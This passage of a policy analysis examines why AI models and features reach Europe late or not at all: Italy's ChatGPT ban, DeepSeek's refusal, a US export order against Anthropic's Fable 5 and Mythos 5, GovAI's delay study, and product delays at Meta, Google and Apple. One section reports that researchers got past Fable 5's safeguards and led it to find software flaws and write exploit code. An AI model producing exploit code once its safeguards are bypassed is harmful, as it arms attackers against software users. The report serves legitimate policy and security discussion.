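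OpenAI did give users worldwide one substantial control. On 25 April, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, it let them turn off their chat history, which also kept those conversations out of training. The timing suggests Italian influence, but Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, said the feature came from months of work and not from the ban. Italian pressure may still have sped up that work, since a company under investigation has a reason to finish such a feature quickly.

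Italians could still reach OpenAI's models during the block. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on one of them, stayed available in Italy, and a developer put up PizzaGPT, a website that passed Italians' questions to OpenAI through the API. Other people looked for ways to disguise their location. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with other EU countries and estimated that Google searches about VPNs were 52.2 points higher than expected on the first working day after the block, and 20.6 points higher on average over the working week. These are points on Google's relative index of search interest, not percentages of the population. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from, rose by roughly 9%.

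The same study followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in the first two working days. It then recovered, which Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute to people getting around the block. The evidence for this is indirect because they couldn't observe who was using ChatGPT. They also found no significant drop in the programmers' total activity, even in those first two days.

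A longer study suggests that the block kept many people out. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal over 16 weeks, using data on 88,022 GitHub users. During the four weeks without ChatGPT, Italians' output of code and new projects fell by 6.4% relative to the others, and they took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages. A drop lasting weeks would have been unlikely if nearly every programmer who wanted ChatGPT had quickly found a VPN. These programmers also had better technical skills than most ChatGPT users.

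The Garante accepted an imperfect block and never demanded that OpenAI keep out every Italian with a VPN. OpenAI had more to gain from an agreement than access to Italy, because other European privacy authorities could have made the same objections. Those authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT during the block, and the Garante's investigation continued after the service returned. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company appealed.

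### DeepSeek's refusal

The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose free chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante gave the two companies behind the service 20 days to say what personal data they collected, where they got it, what they used it for, and whether they stored it in China. By the next day the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy.

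DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante rejected this and on 30 January ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek did not offer changes to get the order lifted. People who had already installed the app could still try to use it, and the press reported at the time that the website was still reachable from Italy.

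The order also had no effect on the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, which the company had published days earlier under a licence that lets anyone use them. An Italian business could run R1 on its own computers, or use a copy hosted by an American cloud company, without sending any data to China. Blocking an app therefore does little to keep an open-weight model out of a country, though the order didn't necessarily fail, since the Garante was worried about where people's data went.

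OpenAI had more reason to care about Italy than DeepSeek did. OpenAI was selling subscriptions and wanted European business customers. DeepSeek gave its chatbot away, had no office in the EU, and could expect the Garante to have trouble collecting a fine in China. It did later cooperate with another Italian regulator, giving the competition and consumer authority binding commitments about warning users that the chatbot can produce false information.

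### The US order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work.

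Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify flaws in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks called the result a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them too.

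On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign national access to it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the models could end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). However, the restriction covered foreigners from every country.

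Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter barred Anthropic from sending the models out of the United States and from releasing them to foreigners inside the country. The second restriction relies on a rule about "deemed exports", which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign under this rule. A German engineer in Seattle on a temporary work visa therefore lost access, but the order did not require Anthropic to cut off a German colleague with permanent residence.

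Anthropic could have handled the territorial restriction by refusing connections from abroad, much as OpenAI had handled Italy's order. But that would not have resolved the status of millions of people in the United States whose citizenship it didn't know. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. It later explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its older models remained available.

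Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a foreign employee could reach a restricted model through a company's sales software or coding tools without logging in to Claude. Some systems automatically switch to the newest model, so a company might be using Fable 5 without having decided to. The law firm advised companies to search their systems for such connections and to work out which of their staff were foreign nationals, which Anthropic couldn't have done for them.

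Anthropic had an interest in making the order look unworkable, and a worldwide shutdown put more pressure on the government than a partial one would have. Its explanation is still convincing. Rozenshtein, a law professor who found the government's legal case plausible, accepted that the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality. Mistakes would also have been risky, because the US government can impose civil penalties for illegal exports without proving intent.

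Lawyers disagreed about whether the Commerce Department had the power to do this, because customers who use a model through an API never receive its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would have given the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have it. The department could counter that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

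### How the two models came back

The government relaxed the restrictions on Mythos 5 first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to Anthropic's own foreign staff and to the organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he could change the list at any time and that Fable 5 remained restricted. Around 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic described them as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

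The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still working with the government to give more of its Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, access to Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

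Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that acts as a filter. It blocked the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When it stopped a Fable 5 user's request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. The company admitted that the classifier would also stop harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic put this safeguard into the version of Fable 5 that it sold everywhere, so a programmer in Milan could have a harmless request blocked because of the company's dispute with the US government. A separate version for Americans, with a weaker classifier abroad, would have made no sense because the government was worried about misuse by foreigners. OpenAI, by contrast, could give Europeans a right to object without giving it to Americans, and the Garante had no reason to oppose this.

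### Territory, nationality and the home government

The wording of an order partly determines whether a developer can limit its effect to one market. Italy's order concerned users in Italy, whom OpenAI could identify well enough from their internet addresses. The American order also concerned foreigners in the United States, whom Anthropic couldn't identify from the data it normally collects. The cost of identifying customers, a term in Siegmann and Anderljung's inequality, was therefore close to zero in the Italian case and prohibitive for Anthropic that evening in the American one.

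Nationality can be checked, as defence companies do for staff who work with controlled technology. Given a few months, Anthropic could have asked its users for passports, but many would have refused and some would have borrowed an American's account. The Commerce Department's letter of 26 June replaced the nationality test with something easier to apply, a list of organisations whose foreign employees were also allowed access. Anthropic had a relationship with each organisation, so it could restore their access without asking anyone for a passport. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in a similar way that day, to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government.

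The lack of warning also mattered. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). An order with 90 days' notice might have led Anthropic to build a separate service for verified Americans, but the government lifted the controls after less than three weeks, so it is not known whether Anthropic would have done so.

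EU law mostly applies by territory. The GDPR protects people who are in the EU, regardless of nationality, and the Commission's power to withdraw a model covers only the EU market. If the Commission used that power, a developer could respond as OpenAI did in Italy. Personal data in training material is the exception, because a web page seldom shows whether the people it mentions live in Europe. A developer trying to remove Europeans' data would face a sorting problem much like Anthropic's.

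The other difference is that the order came from Anthropic's home government. OpenAI could comply with Italy's order by leaving Italy, and DeepSeek, based in China, could largely ignore the Garante. Anthropic has its headquarters and much of its staff in the United States, so it could not escape the order by giving up a market. The EU has similar power over Mistral, but not over the American developers whose models it most wants to regulate. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch" and called for the EU to become less dependent on American AI. The order's reference to nationality made no difference to their constituents, because a plain export ban would also have cut off Europe. Under such a ban, however, Anthropic's customers in the United States could have kept both models.

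## How often frontier models have reached Europe late or not at all

Government orders like those against ChatGPT and Fable 5 are rare. More often, a developer launches a model in the United States and chooses to release it in Europe later or not at all. The fullest count of these decisions is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research organisation that also published Siegmann and Anderljung's work on the Brussels effect. The paper covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026.

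The study counts a release as delayed if it reached the EU or the UK after its US launch, and as a non-release if it never arrived. For each delay or non-release, the researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason. The four companies made 375 releases in eight years, nearly one a week, so the count must include many smaller models and variants as well as the flagships.

Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%, so the combined rates for the other three companies were lower than the overall ones. If, hypothetically, Meta had made 75 of the 375 releases, it would account for about 20 of the roughly 41 EU cases, and the combined EU rate for the others would be about 7%.

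Delays and non-releases in Europe became less common over time, and GovAI found none among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests this was because the companies had turned from research groups into businesses, with proper compliance teams and more to gain from selling everywhere, and because regulators had made it clearer how privacy law applies to chatbots.

### What the 68 cases are

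The study lists 68 delays and non-releases. It tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The other three fall into neither group.

The total of 68 appears to add the EU and UK cases together, so a model that was late or never released in both markets counts twice. The EU's 11% of 375 is about 41 and the UK's 7% is about 26, which add up to 67, and rounding can explain the missing one. The 68 cases could be 68 different models only if no model was late in both markets, which is hard to believe because the markets are neighbours with similar privacy laws. If every model that was late in the UK was also late in the EU, the cases involve only about 41 models.

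The double counting also affects the estimate of how much of the European problem is due to regulation. Regulation was the main cause of 82% of the cases in the two markets combined, but the share for the EU alone could be different. If all 12 cases with other main causes were in the EU, regulation would still be the main cause of 29 of the EU's 41 cases, or 71%. Depending on how many of those 12 were in the EU, the EU cases caused mainly by regulation make up between 8% and 11% of all 375 releases, so the main finding still holds.

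In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) blames data protection rules for all of the 11% and says they are stalling AI adoption. But GovAI's study found other causes too, and it measured when models became available, not how many people or businesses used them.

### Why privacy law and not the AI Act

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially as it applied to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text-only models. GovAI's summary doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that a phone sending live video to a model also captures the faces and voices of passers-by who haven't signed up for the service.

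The UK is a useful comparison because it kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU. The gap between the EU's 11% and the UK's 7% is about 15 releases, which gives a rough idea of how much EU-specific factors matter beyond the law both markets share. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of how the law applies to training and running language models.

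British practice fits this explanation. According to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*, the UK's privacy regulator supervised leading developers for two years and found serious weaknesses. Many didn't sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal data, and they paid too little attention to the people affected when they argued for relying on legitimate interests. Several large developers then improved their practices or promised to. Italy's regulator, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT first and negotiated afterwards. A developer that fears being stopped has more reason to wait. Still, enforcement may not explain the whole gap, since a product that works well only in English can be ready for the UK before it is ready for countries such as Poland.

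The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked anything. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten of the 96 months, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later.

Those ten months do provide some evidence about duties that nobody can yet enforce, because they include the five months with no late public releases. Developers don't seem to have held models back to finish their paperwork, and some didn't finish it. When enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted 20 missing summaries of training data. The published summaries often had obvious gaps. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge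 public archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody can check which pages went into the model. A duty to write documents gives a developer little reason to delay a model as long as it can release the model first and complete the documents later.

### What a count of late releases misses

Every release counts equally toward the 11%, so a minor variant that arrived a week late matters as much as a flagship that never came. To see whether Europeans missed the best models, GovAI also looked at whichever model ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The UK never had to wait for the top model, but the EU waited 71 days for Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app.

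Even Claude 3 Opus was late only for some Europeans. Anthropic launched the model in March 2024, before opening its web app to the EU, so Europeans were waiting for the app more than for the model. The API opened in the EU and the US at the same time. A software company in Berlin could build on Claude 3 Opus from the first day, while a teacher in the same city could not open an account to chat with it.

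*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of holding back open weights, proposes recording four dates for each model: when it was announced, when access through the developer's servers began, when its weights were published, and when particular groups actually began using it. One date may not be enough. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot made Kimi K3 available to customers online on 16 July 2026 but didn't release the weights for download until 27 July. Separate dates would also help with Meta's licence restrictions, since Europeans may have copies of a model that they aren't allowed to use.

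The study is weakest in attributing causes, because it relies largely on what companies choose to make public. A company lobbying against European rules would rather blame them for a late launch than admit that it was short of chips or that its product didn't work well in Italian. That could inflate the 56. The study may also miss some regulatory delays, since a company in private talks with a regulator might give no reason or an unrelated one. "Regulation" can also mean that the model would break the law, that the company's lawyers are unsure, or that the company hopes disappointed customers will put pressure on the regulator. These situations call for different remedies, and public statements seldom show which one applies.

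The sample also has only four companies, and one of them has more than twice the average rate. Adding Tencent, which excludes the EU from some of its licences, would probably raise the European figure, and adding Mistral, which launches its models in Europe, would lower it.

The biggest problem with using launch delays to study the Brussels effect is the baseline, the US launch date, because EU law can change that date too. If a developer postpones a launch everywhere until its European safety report is ready, the model reaches Europe and the US on the same day and counts as on time. The same is true if the developer leaves disputed data out of the only version it trains. Fewer delays could therefore mean that EU law has become easier to comply with, or that developers now plan their worldwide launches around it. The second would be a de facto Brussels effect, but comparing launch dates cannot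 detect it.

### Releases since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two months after the study's data ends. OpenAI's launches since then give no sign that those powers have kept its main models out of Europe, but several of its features have arrived there late.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, initially to a limited set of organisations. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that it was reaching Business and Pro customers a day later. The wider GPT-6 launch followed on 7 October, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced a global rollout to paying customers, with free users to follow from the next day. In November, the Romanian news report *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) described GPT-6.2 as available to subscribers and through the API, and mentioned no regional limits.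 Only the October announcement explicitly covers the whole world. For the other two releases, the evidence that they were available in Europe is that no exclusion was reported. This is decent evidence, because OpenAI usually names the regions it leaves out.

It did so for three features in the same year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes describe Record & Replay, which lets users demonstrate a task on their computer once so that the software can repeat it. Computer History logs what a user does in chosen apps and websites. Dots are agents that run continuously on their own cloud computer and act through the accounts the user has connected.

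| OpenAI launch | Date (2026) | Availability in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Record & Replay (feature) | 18 June | Not at first in the EU, UK or Switzerland |
| Computer History (feature) | 13 August, on the Business plan | Not at first in the EEA, UK or Switzerland; open to Pro users there from 20 August |
| GPT-6 Astra (model) | 3 September, wider from 4 September | No exclusion reported |
| Dots (agents) | 29 September | Not for Pro users in the EEA, UK or Switzerland |
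| GPT-6 in ChatGPT (models) | 7 October | Part of the global rollout |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (models) | 17 November | No exclusion reported |

The EEA (European Economic Area) consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The choice of regions suggests that privacy law is the cause. The AI Act and the Digital Markets Act don't apply in the UK or Switzerland, but both countries have privacy laws similar to the GDPR. All three features handle large amounts of personal data, including data about people who have only sent the user an email. OpenAI may treat these countries as one region for convenience, but the pattern is what we would expect from GovAI's findings.

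OpenAI offers many other features only in the United States, such as a tool that connects ChatGPT to a user's bank accounts. These are poor evidence of the effect of European law, because people in Brazil and Japan can't use them either.

A count of models can also miss restrictions that matter to customers. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI restricted the agent, not the model. The restriction applied only to Pro, a plan for individuals. The announcement placed no such limit on Business Premium, so a European firm could apparently give its staff an agent that they couldn't buy for themselves. Under the GDPR, the company that decides why and how to use personal data carries most of the responsibility. With a business plan, that company is often the employer, while with a personal subscription OpenAI carries more of the responsibility. OpenAI hasn't said that this was its reason for the restriction.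 Its release notes up to 30 October don't record an end to it.

OpenAI (2026) announced Computer History on 13 August for business customers outside the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, and opened it to Pro users in those places a week later. A one-week gap looks more like final legal checks than a redesign for Europe.

Less is known about other developers' releases since August. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI released two smaller GPT-6 models. But there are no confirmed European launch dates for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's later Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4, so none of them can count for or against the trend. It would be premature to conclude from OpenAI's launches alone that enforcement of the AI Act has had no effect on release dates.

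### Models for selected customers

The finding that no public release came late in early 2026 excludes trusted-access models, which developers supply only to organisations they have vetted. GovAI mentions GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and the life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind. Some of these are more capable in their fields than any public model, so a European company could have every public model on time and still lack the best tool for finding flaws in its own software.

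Access to such models depends on the developer's choice of partners and, increasingly, on the US government. In early June 2026, Anthropic agreed to give the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The US order of 12 June then shut out foreign nationals. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that these included people defending the networks of America's partners. The Next Web (2026) reported that the EU had to raise the matter with the White House.

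Access did not return to what it had been before the export controls when they ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which the head of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access at release. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to trusted defenders, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches 'World's Most Intelligent' AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In October, OpenAI offered academic laboratories a free plan, with access to GPT-Rosalind subject to approval, but took applications only from American universities.

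It isn't always clear who made these decisions. British officials saw the handling of Mythos 5.1 as part of a protectionist shift among American technology companies. But sources told Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share the models launched on 22 September with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. That fits the executive order of early June, which, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, provides for a voluntary preview for the US government before any other trusted partner sees a model. Even if the US government goes first, the British institute can still test a model before its public release, as it did with GPT-6 Astra.

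GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Events since June support this for models with strong hacking abilities. But GovAI's method is based on the gap between the two markets, so it would show no delay when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone, even though Europeans lost the model. A gap did open when Mythos 5 returned to American organisations first, but most people couldn't buy that model in either market.

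For an individual subscriber in Europe, privacy law probably still matters more. It is the most likely reason dots launched without European Pro users. The EU could change that by amending or clarifying its own law, though no such change would have given a European bank access to Mythos 5.1. Markeviciute notes that the European Parliament is already considering changes to make the data rules more workable for AI.

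## Products that Meta, Google and Apple held back from the EU

In January 2025, Burke's *Innovation Gap* listed AI products that had reached Europe late or were still missing there, including Google's Gemini, Meta's assistant and Apple's AI features. Burke blamed European regulation in every case, but a regulator had asked the company to wait in only some of them. In others, the company decided by itself to wait, and the product later arrived with no obvious changes.

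Whether a delayed release shows the Brussels effect depends on what the company changed during the delay and whether customers outside Europe got the change too. If only Europeans got the altered product, the company divided its markets.

### Meta's pause on European training data

In May 2024 Meta told its European users that from 26 June it would train AI models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, so users who didn't want this had to object. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, asked Meta to wait, and on 14 June the company announced a pause.

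Meta also delayed the European launch of Meta AI, the assistant it had built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. It argued that it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product without local data.

Meta resumed training in May 2025 after an eleven-month pause. By then it had made the objection form easier to use, given people more notice, and added measures to filter the training data and remove identifying details. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused.

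Meta did not let all users object to AI training on their posts. In September 2024 a Meta executive told an Australian Senate inquiry that Australians could not object, and that Europeans could because of European law. Americans had no such option either. Brazilians got notices and a simpler objection form that year, but only after their regulator had ordered Meta to stop training on their posts.

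Meta launched Meta AI in the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its American debut and 11 months after extending it to a dozen or so other countries. The European version could answer questions in six languages but, unlike the American one, couldn't create or edit images. Meta said it hadn't trained the underlying model on data from its EU users.

In 2024, Meta said it couldn't launch a good assistant in Europe without training on European posts, but it later launched one there two months before that training began. This weakens Meta's argument, although the assistant may have been worse without the posts.

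### The Llama licences

In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text. Meta's concern was the use of European data under the GDPR, not the AI Act. It still planned to release the models in the UK, which has almost the same privacy law, because it found the British regulator more predictable.

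Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of four open-weight models, in September 2024. European companies could use the two text-only models on the same terms as anyone else, but the terms for the two that could interpret images granted no rights to individuals living in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Meta repeated the clause in April 2025 for Llama 4, whose models all handle images. Neither set of terms included an end date for the restriction, and Meta did not publish an altered version for Europe.

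The clause made an exception for end users of products built on the models. A software company in Denver could therefore build a product on Llama 4 and sell it to people in Munich, even though a Munich company could not build the same product.

If Meta was worried that it had trained the models on Europeans' personal data without a valid legal basis, the clause did little about it, because the data would still be in the weights and Europeans would still be using the models. The clause makes more sense as a way to limit Meta's own responsibility for European products, to get European software companies to complain to their governments, or both.

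### Muse

Muse is Meta's personal agent, which can read a user's email, fill in forms and make purchases with the user's approval. At its launch in September 2026, it was available only in the United States. Quintet (2026) noted in *Meta Just Launched Muse, a Personal AI Agent* that Canada's app store did not list it. CNA reported that it was available in Canada by late October. It launched in Australia in November, according to Meta's *Muse Is Now Available in Australia* (2026). Mexico was the first country in Latin America to get it, according to UA.News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in Mexico*.

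The British launch followed in late November. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* reports that the UK's privacy and competition authorities talked to Meta before the launch. Meta agreed to a voluntary scheme for monitoring and reporting, and changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. It isn't clear whether Americans got the new terms.

Meta has not launched Muse in the EU or announced a date for doing so. It has not publicly blamed a European law, and Canadians and Australians also had to wait, so Muse's absence from the EU may just be part of a gradual rollout.

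Privacy law alone is a poor explanation, since the UK's is similar to the EU's. The Digital Markets Act is a better candidate because it applies to Meta in the EU but not in the UK. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) explains that Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect to Muse automatically if they are in the same Accounts Centre. In the EU, Meta would probably have to ask for consent first and offer a less personalised alternative to people who refused. Meta would have to change the sign-up process to do this, but could use the same model.

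The British version also uses people's interactions with Muse to improve Meta's AI unless they turn the setting off. After the 2024 dispute, Meta might expect European regulators to ask about this default.

### Google's chatbot

Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023. On 10 May it extended Bard to 180 countries and territories but left out the EU. It planned to launch there in mid-June, but postponed the launch after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) said that Google had not given it a detailed briefing or a data protection impact assessment, which sets out a new service's privacy risks and how the company will reduce them.

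Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July 2023, nearly four months after the American launch but only nine weeks after most of the world got it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) said that Google had told users more about how it handled their data and changed their controls over it. Google also promised to review the service after three months and report to the DPC.

These were changes to notices and settings, much like those OpenAI had made for Italy that spring. Google could show the notices to everyone at almost no cost, but the DPC doesn't specify in its account how many of the changes reached users elsewhere, or which controls Google had been planning anyway.

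Google offered Bard in Britain from the first day, although Britain's privacy law is nearly the same as the EU's. Canada, which has a different law and no part in the Irish Data Protection Commission's inquiry, didn't get Bard until February 2024. A product's absence from a country therefore isn't enough to show that the country's privacy law was the obstacle.

In December 2023, Google moved Bard to a new model, Gemini Pro, in about 170 countries and territories, but not in the EU or the UK. Google said it was working with regulators there. Bard remained available in both places, but it ran on the older model for another eight weeks, until 1 February 2024.

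### Google's AI search

Google launched AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above its ordinary search results, in the United States in May 2024. In October it extended them to more than 100 countries outside the EU. They reached eight EU countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, in March 2025, ten months after the American launch and five months after the October expansion.

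Google's AI Mode, which lets people search through conversation, came to the EU faster. It opened to all American users in May 2025, to 180 countries in August, and to much of the EU about seven weeks later, in October.

Google did not attribute either delay to a particular law. The Digital Markets Act bars it from favouring its own services in search results, and a summary at the top of the page could draw complaints that it is doing so. Publishers also object that people who read the summary have less reason to visit their websites. Google left France out of the first European launches of both products. In March 2024 the French competition authority had fined Google €250 million, partly for using publishers' material for Bard without telling them.

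Google seems to have made no major changes to either product for Europe, and the legal questions were still open when they launched. In December 2025 the Commission began an antitrust investigation into how Google uses publishers' content for both products. Google evidently accepted some legal uncertainty, which makes it harder to say that the law had prevented an earlier launch.

### Apple Intelligence

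In June 2024, Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools for writing, images and notifications. Later that month it said iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get them that year. It cited the interoperability rules of the Digital Markets Act, which cover rivals' access to a phone's operating system.

Apple's AI tools started to reach users outside the EU in late October 2024 but did not reach iPhones and iPads in the EU until the end of March 2025, according to Laurence in *Siri AI en Europe*. Mac users in the EU could use them from the start if they set their computers to American English.

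When Apple released the delayed features in the EU, it did not announce that it had opened anything to rivals in exchange. The most visible change was support for French, German, Italian and Spanish, which people outside Europe got in the same update. Either Apple had resolved its legal doubts in private or it had waited for the languages, and the outcome doesn't show which.

Apple has held back smaller features for the same stated reason. PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe* lists the ability to control an iPhone from a Mac, live translation through AirPods and some location features in Maps. Apple released live translation in December 2025, three months late, after doing what it described as extra engineering to comply with the Act. This delay fits Apple's account well, since the company said what the problem was, worked on it and released the feature.

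### Siri AI

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant that can use what is on the screen, search the owner's messages and act inside apps. Apple said the same day, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), that it would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that year's software. It would be available there on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. EU users can't use it on the Apple Watch either, because the Watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) lists the Watch among the excluded devices, although early reports, including one in Business Standard, had listed it among those that would have Siri AI.

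Siri AI's availability differs between these devices because the Commission has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad under the Digital Markets Act, but not the Mac's, as Clubic's *Siri AI bloquée dans l'UE sur iPhone, la Commission européenne s'explique* points out. A student in Dublin can therefore ask Siri AI to find an email on her Mac but not on her iPhone.

#### What Apple proposed

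Apple says the Commission interprets the Act as requiring it to let any virtual assistant read and send messages, make purchases, open files and control other apps from the day Siri AI launched in the EU. It argues that attackers can hijack such assistants to steal passwords and photos. PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* quotes Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, as calling the requirement a "very risky experiment" on tens of millions of users.

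As an alternative, Apple designed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent. Rival assistants would send their requests to this software instead of accessing the phone directly, and it would give them the same abilities as Siri AI. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and then introduce the intermediary over 18 months.

The Commission refused Apple's request for an exemption of 18 months or more. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's only", and that nothing in the Act stops a company from introducing new products. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* says that Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply. The Commission considers the exemption illegal, and feared that it would strengthen Apple's position in AI before rivals had a chance to compete.

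The phased rollout and the exemption appear to be the same proposal. For up to 18 months, Siri AI would have had some abilities that ChatGPT or Gemini lacked on the same phone. Apple thought this was acceptable for the sake of safety, while the Commission saw it as the advantage the Act is supposed to prevent.

Both sides are partly right about the law. The Act allows Siri AI but forbids the launch that Apple wanted. It also lets a gatekeeper protect the security of its system if the measures are strictly necessary and proportionate. The published statements don't contain enough technical detail to judge whether a completed Trusted System Agent would have met that test.

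#### The Android decision

Five weeks later, the Commission gave a more detailed answer in a case about Google. Google's assistant, Gemini, was already running on Android phones in the EU. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must open Android to competing assistants. According to Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, this was the first time the Commission had applied this interoperability rule to AI services.

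The decision of 16 July covers 11 features (Bologa, 2026, *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*). Google must open six of them to any app, including access to the microphone, camera and screen. For the other five, such as operating apps by simulated taps and typing, it may require rivals to be certified by Google or an approved independent body. Google's own assistant must meet the same conditions. Users can waive certification for a particular service, which Google says scammers could exploit. Google has appealed, but its draft terms are due on 1 February 2027.

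This decision makes Apple's warning that the Commission would demand access "without the essential protections" look overstated, at least for the features that let an assistant control other apps. The warning is more plausible for the screen and microphone, where the Commission rejected Google's request to restrict access. Rivals don't need a certificate to access them, though user consent and privacy law still apply.

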